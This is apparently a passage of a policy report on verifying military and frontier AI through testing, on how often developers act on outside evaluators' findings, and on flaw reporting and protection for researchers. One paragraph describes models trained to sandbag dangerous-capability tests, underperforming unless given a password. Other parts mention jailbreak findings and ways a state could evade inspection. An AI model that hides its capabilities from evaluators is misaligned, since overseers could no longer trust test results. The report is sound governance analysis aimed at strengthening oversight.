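The United Nations doesn't fill the gap. The scientific panel on AI that it created in August 2025 reviews existing research and has no mandate to test models. Its remit also excludes military AI.

### Rules for testing military AI

American, Chinese, Indian and European experts have agreed on 22 practices for testing military AI. They spent nearly two years developing them in a "track 2" dialogue, where academics and former officials meet but can't commit their governments. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the practices.

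The experts want militaries to test a system in conditions as close as possible to those in which they will use it, including against an enemy trying to deceive it. They recommend testing the whole weapon and its operators as well as the software, and looking for hazards again before using the system somewhere new. They also want militaries to identify catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command and control, and to design tests so that lawyers can check whether a system complies with the laws of war.

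Governments should share lessons with one another, publish parts of their testing process and consider common standards for investigating serious incidents. They should also consider which practices could become binding. Until they have more experience, they should apply the precautionary principle to systems whose effects are uncertain.

These practices do not require a state to let a rival watch its tests, so they could not verify a treaty. They could still make both sides safer, because a weapon that malfunctions could start a war that neither government wanted. A country therefore has good reason to want its enemy's weapons to work as intended, and it benefits from adopting the practices even if its rival ignores them.

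The summary sets no minimum amount of testing, though, and rare errors require a lot of it. To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophic error happens in fewer than one use in 10,000, a military would need about 30,000 independent trials without such an error. It would have to run most of them in simulation and then show that the simulation was realistic.

No government is known to have adopted the practices. The nearest official step is the agreement Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two versions of it, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that destroyed a single truck on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second.

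Bessent mentioned no way of checking compliance, and one would be hard to devise. A test could establish whether a weapon's software can fire without a person's approval, but the owner could quickly change that setting after the test. Formal approval may also mean little, since an officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. The practices' advice to test people and machines together would help a military find this problem in its own forces, but a rival would rarely get to see the test.

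### A shared institution

An international testing body might be more acceptable to both sides than tests by a rival. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that would bring together developers and third-party evaluators. It would decide which evaluations matter most, delegate them to accredited evaluators, and help coordinate the response when a test finds a serious risk.

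They argued mainly that a central body would simplify coordination. If five developers, six evaluators and ten governments each had to deal separately with every member of the other two groups, there would be 140 relationships, compared with 21 if each dealt only with a central body. They also worried that developers would favour undemanding evaluators, and that evaluators would duplicate some tests and neglect others.

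Developers, evaluators and governments have since formed separate groups of their own, but nobody has combined them into the proposed consortium.

The proposal was also poorly suited to verification between rivals, though that was not its main purpose. In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six third-party evaluators of large-scale risks, five American and one British. One of the paper's 15 authors worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers. China would probably insist on its own evaluators and an equal say in choosing the tests, and the United States would then worry about what information those evaluators took back to China.

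Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider an international AI regulator unrealistic in the near term. They propose that national bodies accredit evaluators and develop common procedures through a looser network. This is more achievable, but each government would vouch for its own evaluators, which doesn't help much when the governments distrust each other.

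### Why the nuclear comparison is misleading

People who want an international AI inspectorate often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Much of its work is bookkeeping. For each site, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and ends with 104 kg, then 1 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error may explain the difference, but inspectors know to ask about it. They also know what amount would be serious, because the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

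The same calculation doesn't work for an AI model, because copying the weights leaves the original unchanged and nothing is missing. Unlike plutonium, a model can also become more dangerous after the test if its owner trains it further on hacking or gives it better tools. And the state can withhold its most dangerous model from inspection.

Nuclear inspectors have faced that last problem too. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the nuclear material Iraq had declared. The agency later gained wider access and began taking environmental samples, because work with nuclear material leaves traces. A model stored on a disk leaves no such traces, but large training runs use a lot of electricity and chips, so the better comparison is between nuclear material and the hardware that trains models.

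### What a test proves about a promise

Suppose two states promise not to deploy any model that scores above 22% on ExploitBench. One state submits a model, and the other's evaluators measure a score below the limit. That result applies only to the copy they tested, with the harness and budget they used.

Even that finding is unreliable for models that score near the limit. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, and the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later gave the same model 24%, so GLM-5.2 would have complied with the agreement under one score and broken it under the other. The treaty would have to specify the test's settings in advance, which would make it easier for developers to train models that do badly on that particular test.

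A state that wants to keep a capable model also wants it to score badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and might train it to do so. Evaluators usually worry about a model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, of its own accord. Researchers have built models that perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A little further training on good answers often restores the hidden ability, so evaluators would need permission to train their rival's model. Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement in which outsiders can run any procedure on a model without being able to copy its weights. They prefer tests on the developer's premises but consider them unfeasible at present.

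The evaluators would next have to show that the tested model is the one in use. A digital fingerprint of the weights can prove that two files are identical, but only if the evaluators can take fingerprints on the machines that run the deployed model. For a public chatbot, they could ask the live service and the tested copy the same questions and compare the answers, but they can't do this with a model inside a military headquarters.

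The hardest part of testing a rival state's AI is showing that the rival has no other model. Suppose the inspecting state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is hiding a dangerous one. The rival would submit a harmless model for testing whether or not it was hiding another. A clean result is therefore equally likely in both cases, and the estimate should stay at 20%, however rigorous the test was.

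Now suppose surprise inspections of data centres would find a hidden model half the time. After one inspection that finds nothing, the probability of cheating falls to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

A second clean inspection, if independent of the first, lowers the probability that the state is cheating to about 6%. Here even a mediocre search is more useful than a perfect test, because a cheating state is less likely than an honest one to pass the search.

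A bad result is much more informative. If a deployed model takes over a test network that the agreement says it must not be able to take over, its owner has broken the agreement, and no amount of further paperwork changes that. Tests are therefore better at proving a breach than at proving compliance, and how much they help depends on the promise:

| Promise | What a test of the submitted model shows | What else the other side would need |
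|---|---|---|
| Not to publish the weights of a dangerous model | Whether a published model breaks the promise | Very little, since anyone can download the model |
| Not to offer the public a dangerous service | Whether the tested version is too capable | Regular comparison with the live service |
| Not to give AI control of certain weapons | Almost nothing, because the same model can advise or fire | Access to the weapons, their software and records of their use |
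| Not to build a dangerous model | Nothing about models the state has not submitted | Chip counts, power records, inspections and informants |

Counting chips seems the best way to check the last promise. Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 chips running for 90 days, if each can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. A run ten times as large takes about 32,000 chips over the same period. A country can't easily hide that many, but the chips also have innocent uses, so inspectors would need to know what they had been running. The strictest level in the audit proposal is meant to give inspectors this information, but it isn't yet feasible.

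American export records would not be enough to count China's chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and China would presumably want access to American data centres in return. Chip counts would also miss a small team that further trained an existing open model for hacking, which needs far less computing power than training a new one.

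An agreement on open weights would be the easiest to start with, because neither side has to admit inspectors. But published weights cannot be recalled if a later test finds a danger. The release of Kimi K3 suggests a partial remedy, which is to test a model while it is available only as an online service. Moonshot released the model online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes reported their results on 23 July, having run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. If they had found something alarming, Moonshot would have had up to four days to reconsider publishing the weights.

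## What companies did with 1,120 outside findings

If the British and American institutes had found something alarming in Kimi K3, they would have depended on Moonshot to act on it. Most outside evaluators can publish what they find, but the developer decides whether to fix the model.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines how often developers respond to outside findings. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and looked for public evidence that anyone had responded.

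### From 1,120 findings to 154

The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, about 2.5 per report. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings that could be followed up. Each rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard under developers' published safety frameworks. The other 909 failed at least one of these conditions, for example because the result was reassuring or too general to attribute to one company.

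Using the developers' own frameworks makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as trivial, since the industry has said that such hazards matter. But most frameworks focus on catastrophes, so a finding that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to lonely teenagers might not qualify, even if it were serious.

Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. The 86% applies only to the 179, and the 154 make up 14% of the original 1,120 findings.

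Governments did little more. Casper and colleagues documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. This is partly because, for most of the period, few authorities had a legal power designed for acting on a bad test result. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the last month the study covers, and the White House completed its testing framework in the same month.

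### What counts as a response

The study defines a company response as a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company must have documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Suppose an evaluator reports a jailbreak that gets dangerous biology answers out of a chatbot. The company might do any of these things:

| What the company does | Documented response? |
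|---|---|
| Adds a filter and credits the evaluator's report in a public note | Yes, if the filter is proportionate to the risk |
| Adds the same filter and announces "improved safeguards" | No |
| Adds the same filter and tells only the evaluator | No |
| Thanks the evaluator in public and changes nothing | No |
| Ignores the report | No |

In two of the four cases that don't count, the company has fixed the flaw.

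Amazon published a fuller record of its trial of attack planning and the repairs it had made. But Amazon ran that trial itself, so the record is only an example of how a company could document its response to an outsider's findings.

CAISI's finding that a common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's most secure model was much harder to address because DeepSeek could not add a safeguard to copies people had already downloaded. It could make its next model more resistant, but under the study's definition this would count only if DeepSeek said CAISI's finding was the reason.

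### How much a missing record proves

The 86% is a measure of public documentation, and the share of findings that companies really left alone could be much lower. If companies quietly acted on a fraction *q* of the 154 undocumented cases, the true response rate would be

(25 + 154*q*) / 179

If *q* is zero, companies responded to 14% of the significant findings. If they quietly acted on a quarter of the undocumented cases, the rate would be 35%, and at half it would be 57%. Companies would have responded to most of the findings if *q* were above about 42%. The study doesn't estimate *q*, so it can't show whether companies ignored most of the findings or acted on them without saying so.

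There are some reasons to think *q* is well above zero. A company that already planned to improve a filter may see no need to credit an outsider, and its lawyers may prefer not to admit that the old filter was faulty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Repairs prompted by these private exchanges might not be publicly recorded.

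Security is the best reason for a company to stay silent, because describing a repair can help attackers find systems that still lack it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers had weaponised 42% of exploited software vulnerabilities before anyone disclosed them publicly. Secrecy would not have helped with those, but it might have delayed attacks using the other 58%. Even so, a company can usually say that it has fixed a weakness in its biology filter, and who reported it, without describing the attack. Security is a good reason to leave out details and wait some weeks or months before publishing, but it does not adequately explain a record that is still empty two years later.

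Non-disclosure agreements distort the record of how companies respond to outside findings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5 could publish freely about the released model, but needed approval to publish work from the confidential period before release. A flaw that OpenAI fixed during that period might never be reported, and omitting such cases makes developers look less responsive than they are. A company could also block publication of a finding it had ignored, which would make it look more responsive than it is.

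Companies also had less than four months to answer findings from August 2026 before the study came out. A finding about a model that its developer has since retired may need no repair. The 154 cases aren't independent either, since several reports can describe the same weakness, and one company that routinely doesn't respond could account for many of them. Classification errors are a smaller concern, because if the researchers had wrongly rejected ten responses as too vague or too weak, the correct figure would be 80% instead of 86%.

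Even a documented response doesn't prove that the flaw is gone, because a company can announce a new filter that stops only the exact prompts in the report.

The study's conclusion allows for much of this. Based on the information available, Casper and colleagues write that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify. They don't conclude that companies did nothing about the 154 findings. The count also doesn't cover every way evaluations might matter. A developer that expects an outside test may strengthen its safeguards beforehand, which would produce no adverse finding to respond to.

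A similar count in China has the same ambiguity. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, nine of them by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies may have tested them privately.

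A missing record is weak evidence that companies are negligent. But a government that relies on outside testing to manage security risks has to know whether a reported danger still exists, and a repair it can't see does little to help it find out. The study is strong evidence of this narrower problem, because the public record would leave such a government uninformed about most of the significant findings.

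### What data would settle it

The easiest check would be to ask the evaluators whether, for each of the 154 findings, the company contacted them, promised a repair or let them test it. Companies could also let an auditor search their internal records for when each report arrived and what engineers changed afterwards.

Retesting would give better evidence of whether the flaws remain. Suppose researchers picked 50 of the 154 at random, repeated the original tests on the developers' current models, and found that 20 of the flaws were gone. They could then estimate that 40% of all 154 were gone, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. If the 25 documented responses had also worked, between 39% and 58% of the significant findings would no longer be a problem.

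That still wouldn't show that the outside findings caused the repairs, because newer models may resist old attacks for unrelated reasons. To find out, researchers would need to compare the reported flaws with similar ones that nobody had reported to the company. If the reported flaws disappeared much faster, outside testing probably led to the repairs. If a company fixed only the exact attacks in the report while close variants kept working, that would show it had read the report but made only a superficial repair.

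The security company Gray Swan runs its own private tests on each new release and publishes the scores. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt breaks through a model's chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. After a few more releases, the tracker could show whether a developer's weaknesses are shrinking, regardless of what the developer announces, but it can't by itself show why.

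### Duties to respond in other industries

Casper and colleagues also compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modelled on those sectors. American practice gives an idea of what such mechanisms involve:

| Sector | What happens after an adverse finding |
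|---|---|
| Food | When a company recalls a product, it checks that its customers received the notice and acted on it. The regulator can order a recall if the company refuses. |
| Drugs | After a warning letter, the manufacturer normally has 15 working days to explain how it will correct the violations. The regulator closes the case only once it has checked the corrections. |
| Energy | A nuclear plant cited for a violation normally has to state the reason, what it has done, what it will still do, and when it will comply fully. |
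| Transport | The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer a safety recommendation from the accident investigators, and must give reasons for refusing. |
| Finance | An audit firm has 12 months to fix faults in its quality controls. If it doesn't, the inspectors' criticisms become public. |

An AI company that receives a report from METR or an academic usually doesn't have to reply, meet a deadline or let the evaluator check a fix.

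The comparison is limited because most of these bodies act under a statute and apply written standards, while an AI evaluator may be a nonprofit with a new method and a disputed result. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. It would be unreasonable to make a company rebuild a model whenever any outsider published a worrying number. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) points out that assessments against defined standards can trigger required repairs or determine whether a product may enter the market. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to say which findings should have those consequences.

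Oversight in established industries can also be patchy. *The Watchtower Imperative*, which argues for mandatory outside oversight, reports that only 9% of AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release.

The transport rule seems the best one to copy first, because it requires a response but allows refusal. A developer would have to state in writing, by a deadline, whether it accepted a serious finding and what it would do about it, and give reasons if it refused. The burden would be modest, since the study's 211 adverse findings arrived over 42 months, or about five a month for the whole industry.

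The finance rule suggests that the developer's answer could stay between the developer, the evaluator and a regulator during the repair, then become public after a fixed period. Twelve months would be too long for AI, since OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its flagship after little more than two. The evaluator should also get enough access to repeat the test, because it is otherwise hard for outsiders to check whether the developer made the promised repair.

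Current American arrangements mostly leave companies to decide how to respond to findings. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord six developers signed with the White House in September is voluntary. According to Desai, the accord has a company's own teams deal with the risks that assessments identify, while an independent board committee oversees the findings and the responses. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The committee could still be useful if it recorded every finding and asked what had happened to it.

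New York law adds little on this point. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* notes that developers there don't have to share the results of outside assessments with regulators. The state might therefore not know that a developer had a finding to address. In Europe, the AI Office can require a developer to add safeguards, but it has not yet done so publicly.

Proposals for new American rules differ mainly over who could stop a release after a bad assessment. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a comparison by fathomai, finds that OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role, while Anthropic would let it block or deter the deployment of a model with unacceptable risks. A third proposal, GAAIA, would have attorneys general ask a court for an order. The newsletter's publisher, Fathom, promotes independent verification and so has a stake in the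 outcome. Going to court would be slower than a government veto, but a judge would have to hear the developer's side. Anthropic complained that it never got a proper hearing when the government made it withdraw Fable 5.

### Standard reports for flaws

A duty to respond is easier to enforce if findings arrive in a form that the company can act on, but at present many don't. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) describes what people usually do when they find a flaw in an AI system. They either tell nobody because they don't know whom to tell or how, email a single company, or post the flaw on social media so that nobody else gets the credit first.

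Longpre, a researcher at MIT, worked on the problem with experts from universities, security, the AI industry and civil society. They start from the premise that no company can find every failure in its systems itself. Longpre estimates that about a billion people were using these systems in April 2025, in dozens of languages, some of which a company's testers may not speak fluently. Journalists, doctors, lawyers and ordinary users will see failures that the testers never thought to look for.

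Longpre's group proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. It would include whatever the company needs to reproduce the problem and judge how urgent it is, probably the exact model version, the prompts, how often the flaw appeared and what harm it could do. Evaluators already struggle to report several of these consistently.

The report would then go to everyone who could help fix the problem. A universal jailbreak might work on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so telling only one of them leaves users of the others exposed. If someone planted harmful material in training data, the companies that supplied the data need to know, and so may firms such as Cursor and Perplexity that build products on other companies' models. Sending the report to all of them would have answered Nicholas Carlini's question about whom to tell.

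Sharing a flaw more widely also means more people could leak it before anyone has fixed it. Traditional software security manages the same problem by having the finder stay silent until an agreed deadline while the companies prepare a fix. Deadlines will work less well for models with open weights, because their developers can't fix the copies already in use. For those models, a coordinator would have to weigh the benefit of warning users against the risk of informing attackers.

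A shared form would also help with the problem in the Belfer study. If each report had a reference number and the company cited that number when it made a repair, researchers could trace the repair to the finding without guessing. The company could cite the number without explaining how the attack worked.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a system for reporting harm or malfunctions that occur in ordinary use of AI, similar to the adverse event reporting systems long used in healthcare and transport. They argue that many risks depend on context and appear only after release, too late for pre-deployment tests to catch. Such a system could receive far more than five reports a month, so somebody would have to sort them before any duty to respond applied.

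### Protection for the people who report them

Outside researchers also need protection from the companies whose models they test. Trying to get around a model's safeguards usually breaks its terms of use, and a researcher who asks fifty versions of a question about pathogens looks like an attacker to a monitoring system. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that companies' policies often discouraged it.

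An open letter quoted by the security company Duo asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop developers from closing researchers' accounts for doing the research. Both are necessary, because researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need access to the model to finish a study.

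Criminals could claim to be researchers to gain protection. Protecting only people who report what they find helps, since somebody who finds a dangerous flaw and doesn't report it has no claim to good faith. Companies could also ask people who want to test the most dangerous subjects to register beforehand. But if companies choose whom to register, they can keep out their critics, so rejected applicants would need a way to appeal.

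Companies have adopted parts of this. In 2023 several leading developers promised the White House they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. By April 2025, Longpre said, OpenAI and Anthropic had started bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) records that Microsoft takes part in such programmes too. But rewards for ordinary software flaws were still far better established. Google alone had paid researchers $12 million for them in a year.

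The ban on retaliation in the EU's code of practice goes further than most company policies, but it covers only the most capable models and the evaluators whom developers accept. It does less for a doctor or journalist who comes across a dangerous answer by chance. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a June paper on flaw reporting, argues that policy discussions still centre on pre-release testing by companies and their contracted evaluators, and overlook people who test without a contract.
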